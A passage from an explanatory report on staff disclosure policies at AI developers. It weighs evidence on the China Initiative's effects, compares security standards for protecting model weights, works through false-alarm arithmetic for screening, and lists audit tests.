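Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. They were responding to the penalty for an error as well as to the question itself, and the simplest way to avoid an error was not to apply.

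The survey probably overstates the fear. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case, distributed it through its members and Chinese-American professional associations, so people who felt affected had more reason to reply. Respondents also knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the respondents a convenience sample, so the percentages do not describe all Chinese-American scientists. The initiative was also not the only cause of fear. Among the reasons for feeling unsafe, 67% of respondents chose government investigations and 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence.

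Also, not everyone who thinks about leaving does so. Stanford SCCEI's research brief *Reverse Brain Drain?* reports that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the initiative began, based on the study's publication records. But departures had already been rising for years, China was offering generous funding, and the later figures include the pandemic, so the records don't establish how many scientists left because of the prosecutions.

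A separate study, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, looked at investigations of foreign ties by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Scientists who had worked with China published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their work had less impact. This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than a survey of intentions. Neither study covers AI companies, whose staff don't depend on federal grants and can change employers more easily than professors can. The problem could be worse for a developer, because a researcher who finds the questions insulting can join a competitor within weeks.

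### The security case in reply

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that spies were targeting American AI laboratories and that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). On this view, the prosecutions failed because prosecutors chose bad cases and institutions wrote bad forms, and their failure is no reason for employers to stop asking about foreign ties.

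Lyons adds that a company has no way of knowing that a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to China's military. He says that under a 2017 Chinese law, citizens can be imprisoned if they refuse their government's requests. He estimates that prosecutors bring 10 to 20 economic espionage cases a year, compared with thousands of incidents. He gives no source for the number of incidents, and his organisation works in this field, but companies do have reasons to keep thefts quiet. Some disclosure cases also succeeded. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of tax offences and of lying to federal authorities about his paid work for a Chinese university and his part in a recruitment programme.

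The successful case and the failed ones differ mainly in how strong the evidence of lying was. Investigators had asked Lieber direct questions about his role, whereas Hu's forms left room for an honest misunderstanding. A developer can ask its staff an equally direct question, such as "Does any organisation outside this company pay you, or have you agreed to work for one?"

Lyons would make it a crime to knowingly take money or other benefits from organisations the government has designated, but the offence would not cover association, membership or speech. He also warns against treating Chinese people as the enemy, since many take part under pressure or without knowing who is behind an offer. Employers could likewise ask about benefits from such organisations and not about association, membership or speech, and they would lose little information relevant to theft.

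Lyons's testimony overlaps with the complaints of the initiative's critics. He wants a researcher under pressure from Beijing to be able to report it and be protected rather than prosecuted. In 2021 Jim Gates, then president of the American Physical Society, asked the government for a period in which scientists could correct old disclosures. A developer can offer a similar period by promising not to discipline anyone merely for declaring an honest omission late. It can't promise immunity from prosecution, so an employee whose omission was on a government form should see her own lawyer before declaring it.

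## How to write and test a disclosure policy

A disclosure policy sets out what each person must report, to whom and by when, and what the company will do with the answer. The drafter should start with what the company needs to protect, because a policy that starts with someone else's questionnaire will probably include questions that have little to do with AI models.

### List the assets and grade the roles

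The first section described most of the assets that belong on the list: weights, models without guardrails, dangerous-capability test results, and administrator rights. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, also belong on it but are easier to overlook. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

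A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, chat messages, whiteboards and people's heads. An engineer who has never had access to the weights may still be able to explain in conversation how the company trained them. The developer doesn't have to protect both equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that guards its weights at the fourth of five security levels and its insights only at the second, because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

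The next step is to grade each role by the worst harm its holder could do alone. Seniority is a poor guide. A marketing director who never touches a model belongs in the lowest grade, while a junior contractor who maintains backups of the model weights belongs in the highest. The drafter should work from the access system's records, because a job title won't show who gets administrator rights while on call at weekends.

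Before adding disclosure questions for a role, the company should check whether it can reduce the role's access instead, for instance by requiring a second approver for transfers of weights. Experts interviewed for RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* disagreed about how far to reduce access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

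### What each grade should disclose

The three grades below follow Just Security's proposal for vetting foreign staff but apply to everyone, including citizens and contractors. The details are suggestions, and the legal limits in the previous section still apply.

| | General staff | People who test unreleased models | People who can move weights or disable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside ties | Outside jobs, board seats, work for a foreign government, and stakes in competitors or in suppliers they deal with | The same, plus unpaid advice to other AI companies or foreign state bodies, and foreign funding with continuing obligations | The same as testers, plus serious job offers from competitors or foreign state bodies |
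| When to declare a tie | On joining, and before a new one starts | The same | The same, but a job offer within two working days |
| Requests for secrets, or pressure to reveal them | By the next working day | The same day | At once |
| Their own access | Lost devices; access they shouldn't have | The same, plus shared logins | The same as testers, plus any transfer or log change outside an approved task |
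| Other people's conduct | May report any concern | Must report suspected copying or sharing of restricted models or test results | The same as testers, plus altered logs and disabled safeguards |
| Taking a work device abroad | No special rule | Tell security before leaving | Get approval, and take a clean device |
| Checks by the company | Identity and permission to work | The same, plus government lists of restricted people and a review of declared ties | The same as testers, plus a background check and an interview, where the law allows |
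| Confirmation | Once a year | Once a year | Once a year, in a conversation with the reviewer |

No column lists marriages, ordinary debts, medical treatment or holidays, for the reasons given in the section on security clearances. Compulsory peer reports cover events that a colleague can see, much like the list pathogen laboratories use, and leave out judgements about character.

The policy should also list what staff need not report. Without that list, how much employees report will depend on how anxious they are. For example, the policy could say, "You don't need to tell us about relatives abroad, index funds or messages from recruiters, unless someone asks you for confidential information." This would spare the ethics team many unnecessary entries.

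### Recipients, deadlines, outcomes and records

Each kind of report needs a named recipient and an independent substitute for when the recipient is away or involved in the matter. A large developer might name its ethics office, then its general counsel, then the chair of the board's audit committee. A start-up with 30 staff may not have three suitable people, so it could use an outside law firm as the substitute.

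Deadlines should bind the company as well as the employee. The company could reasonably promise to acknowledge a declaration within two working days and decide within ten. If it misses the deadline for a decision, silence could count as approval for general staff, since a missed conflict would usually do limited harm. For people who can move model weights, the declaration should pass automatically to the substitute, and the employee should wait for a decision.

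A review can end in approval, approval with recusal, approval with reduced access, or refusal. The reviewer should record the reasons for the decision and the date any restriction ends or comes up for review. While a review is open, the company may need to suspend someone's access to model weights, but it should not change their pay or rank. Until the checks on a new employee are complete, they can work alongside a colleague who already has access.

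An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision. Suppose a reviewer removes an engineer's access because he mistakes her for someone with the same name who sits on the board of a foreign defence company. She could quickly show the mistake if he had to give her specific written reasons, but not if he wrote only "security concerns". If full reasons would expose a source, the person who hears the appeal should still see the evidence, even if the engineer can't.

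Retention periods depend partly on the law. California requires employers to keep personnel records for at least four years, and these probably include declarations, so a developer in California can't promise to delete them after one year. The GDPR sets no fixed period but forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. A workable rule is to keep records of current ties while the person has access, and records of ended ties until the legal minimum runs out. The company should keep unfounded peer reports out of the accused person's personnel file and delete them as soon as the law permits. An open investigation or lawsuit suspends deletion only for the records it concerns.

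### What the published standards require of staff

Most current thinking on the subject goes back to RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels by the attacker a developer wants to stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top operations of the most capable states at level 5. Level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Level 3 adds programmes for countering insider threats and reporting security risks. Level 4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors and others with influence over the company.

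At level 5, the weights need protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret compartmented information. A developer that applied this standard to people as well as servers would adopt most of the duties of security clearance holders, including the duty to report foreign friends.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, has written a more detailed standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, sort every position into one of five tiers and increase the duties as access grows:

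- Tiers 1 and 2 sign a standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring.
- Tier 3 also reports foreign contacts and accepts restrictions on second jobs.
- Tier 4 also gives notice of travel and accepts that critical operations need two people.
- Tier 5, the custodians of the weights, also accepts special handling rules and restrictions after leaving.

Everyone, even in tier 1, completes a "Private SF-86", a background form modelled on the questionnaire for US security clearances. The company rescreens people every 18 months in tier 1 and every 13 months in tier 5. So the tiers differ much more in their continuing duties than in how much people disclose at the start or how often the company rescreens them.

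The table compares these standards with three others.

| Standard | Disclosure of outside ties | Background checks | Monitoring and other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's report on weights | Not named in the overview of its levels | Vetting of investors and people with influence at level 4 | Insider-threat programme from level 3; integrity tests at level 4 |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, on insights | Not named at levels 1 to 3 | New-hire screening for relevant roles at level 3; government-standard vetting at the top two levels | Exit procedures and protected reporting at level 2; spot checks and analysis of unusual behaviour at level 3 |
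| SL5 Task Force draft | Yes: a background form for everyone, and foreign-contact reports from tier 3 | Yes, with interviews in tiers 4 and 5 | Yes, increasing with each tier |
| Frontier Model Forum's brief | Not named | Not named | Logs, detection of unusual activity, labels on sensitive data, training |
| EU Code of Practice | Not named among its insider-threat measures | Yes, for staff and contractors who could reach unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them | Training in how to recognise and report insider threats |

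The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes a baseline that its member companies broadly share. A company can follow that baseline in full without asking anyone about a second job. The EU Code requires signatories to check people's backgrounds, but those checks can miss ties that begin later.

Developers' safety frameworks focus more on models than on staff. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers and finds that eleven, all but Naver's, cover the security of weights. None of the nine common elements is about what staff must disclose. An employee can't tell from a promise to protect weights against a certain kind of attacker whether to declare a consultancy. Companies revise these frameworks often, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR compared. A compliance officer should therefore look for promises about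 personnel in the framework now in force, because SB 53 holds large developers to what they publish.

Only the SL5 draft clearly requires people to disclose their ties. It is version 0.1, from March 2026, and the Task Force expects to change it considerably. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that doesn't mean either company has adopted it. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that private vetting is inherently limited, and they leave open whether any company could vet its top tier well enough without government help.

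None of these standards presents evidence that disclosure prevents theft. They rest mainly on expert judgement, and only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed in 2024 specialised in insider threats. Developers therefore have reason to copy the cheapest and least intrusive parts first. The graded duties in the SL5 draft fit that description reasonably well, but a clearance-style form for every employee would collect a lot of information from people who can do little harm.

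### The arithmetic of false alarms

A simple calculation shows another drawback of checking everyone. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how many people at AI developers conceal a dangerous tie.

Suppose 4 of a developer's 4,000 staff are concealing something, and the company compares everyone's declaration with outside records. The check catches 75% of the concealers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 3 of the 4 concealers and about 200 innocent people, so only 1.5% of the flags are correct.

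If the company runs the same check on only the 100 people with the most dangerous access, and 2 of the 4 concealers are among them, it will flag an average of 1.5 concealers and about 5 innocent people. Nearly a quarter of the flags will be correct.

| | All 4,000 staff | 100 high-access staff, 2 concealing | 100 staff chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| People concealing a tie | 4 | 2 | 0.1 on average |
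| Correct flags | 3 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| False flags | About 200 | About 5 | About 5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.5% | 23% | 1.5% |

The last column shows where the improvement comes from. Checking fewer people always produces fewer false flags, but the share of correct flags rises only if concealers are more common in the group. In general, if a fraction *p* of the group is concealing something, the check catches a fraction *c* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else, then:

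share of flags that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When this check flags someone, the odds that they are concealing a tie rise 15-fold (75% divided by 5%). Odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 67, and odds of 1 to 49 become about 1 to 3.

Concealers may well be concentrated among people with high access, because a foreign intelligence service has the most to gain from recruiting them. But those people have usually passed more checks already, and a recruiter may prefer someone whom nobody watches. The narrower check also misses the two concealers outside the high-access group. A company can accept that only if those two can do much less damage, which depends on whether it graded the roles correctly.

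The US National Academies did a similar calculation for lie detectors in 2003. They imagined a fairly accurate test given to 10,000 employees including 10 spies, the same rate of one in a thousand. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, it would also wrongly flag 1,598 loyal employees. Setting it to flag fewer people would cut the false flags to 39, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. Most private employers in the United States can't use one, but the same trade-off applies to database searches, software that scores behaviour, and interviews.

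A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an independent check with the same accuracy followed the company-wide one, about 2 concealers and 10 innocent people would be flagged by both, and about 18% of those flags would be correct. Two searches of the same business register are not independent, because both will confuse the same two people who share a name.

How the company responds to a flag matters more than small gains in accuracy. Talking to 200 flagged people for half an hour each takes 100 hours, which a large developer has time for. Suspending all 200 would seriously harm at least 197 who had done nothing wrong. So the company should first ask the person about the flag, and cut their access only if the answer is poor or there is other evidence, such as a log of copied files.

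### Signs that a policy is failing

When no one files a declaration, it usually means that staff don't know the rule or are afraid of it, though some managers take it as proof that all is well. About 5% of working Americans hold more than one job. At that rate, a developer with 4,000 staff would have around 200 people with a second job. Well-paid engineers may moonlight less, but if the company has received only three declarations, the policy isn't working. A sudden drop in declarations just after the company disciplined someone for a late one is a worse sign, because it suggests that people have learned to keep quiet.

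Slow replies also discourage people from reporting. An auditor learns more from the age of the oldest open report than from the average reply time, because a team can answer a hundred easy questions on the day they arrive and leave a report about a vice-president untouched for six months.

A policy that makes everything reportable fails less visibly. The ethics team may see 6,000 declarations a year as a success, even if perhaps a dozen changed anyone's duties or access. With so many to read, reviewers will start to skim. Worse, if the rule is so broad that nearly everyone has broken it, a manager who dislikes an employee can nearly always find an undeclared tie to use against them.

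Executives may be exempt in practice even when the policy covers them. For example, the chief executive's assistant might fill in the form and the general counsel might file it without anyone who has the power to refuse reading it. This gap is serious because executives often have more outside investments than anyone else and can usually get whatever access they ask for. RAND's advice to vet investors and others with influence reflects the same concern about pressure from the top.

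The most dangerous mistake is to let security staff judge their own critics. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, says personnel records are useful because disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues sometimes precede insider crimes. It also warns that using these records raises privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. An engineer who has complained four times that the security team leaves code repositories open could look disgruntled in those records. If the team she criticised can then open a review of her outside ties, other staff will see it as punishment, even if it isn't. Someone outside the team should have to approve any such review, and the people she criticised should take no part in it.

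### Tests for an auditor

An auditor can find most of these failures in a few weeks. The board needs to agree to the tests below in advance, and none should involve a false accusation against a real colleague.

1. Compare the lists. Export the names of everyone who can read or move the weights and compare them with the people in the top grade. Contractors, leavers and people with temporary rights are the likeliest to be missing.
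2. Send a trial report. Ask a volunteer to report an invented approach by a stranger, and record how long the reply takes and who opened the file. Repeat it while the main recipient is on holiday.
3. Give staff some cases. Ask 20 people from different teams what they would do about an unpaid advisory role, a shared login and a recruiter who asks about unreleased models. If their answers differ widely, the wording is at fault.
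4. Look for public ties. Choose top-grade staff at random and compare their declarations with company registers and investment firms' websites. Google learned of Linwei Ding's start-up from his appearance at a public conference, which shows how much such a search can find. The auditor must follow the background-check rules and must not choose people by name or nationality.
5. Follow the chief executive's declaration. Find out who read it, what they decided, and whether the minutes record any recusal.
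6. Hide the names. Give two reviewers the same ten past cases without names, ranks or nationalities, and see whether they reach the original decisions. A case that goes differently once the reviewer doesn't know who it concerns needs an explanation.
7. Count reviews of critics. Within each grade, compare how often the company opened a review of someone in the three months after they raised a concern with how often it did so for everyone else.
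8. Look for deleted records. Take ten entries that the company should have deleted and search for them in mailboxes, spreadsheets and investigators' folders.

A small sample can miss serious errors. If one declaration in ten has a serious error, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is about 18%, so a clean result means very little. With 100 people in the top grade, the auditor should compare every name in the first test instead of taking a sample.

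The seventh test needs particular care because a gap in review rates can have an innocent cause. Suppose 40 testers raised concerns last year and the company then reviewed 6 of them, or 15%, compared with 2% of testers who raised none. A single faulty tool might have led the same team both to complain and to trigger alerts. The auditor should read all six files for the date each review began and the new fact that prompted it. If a file has no such fact, the auditor should report it to the board committee and not to the head of security.
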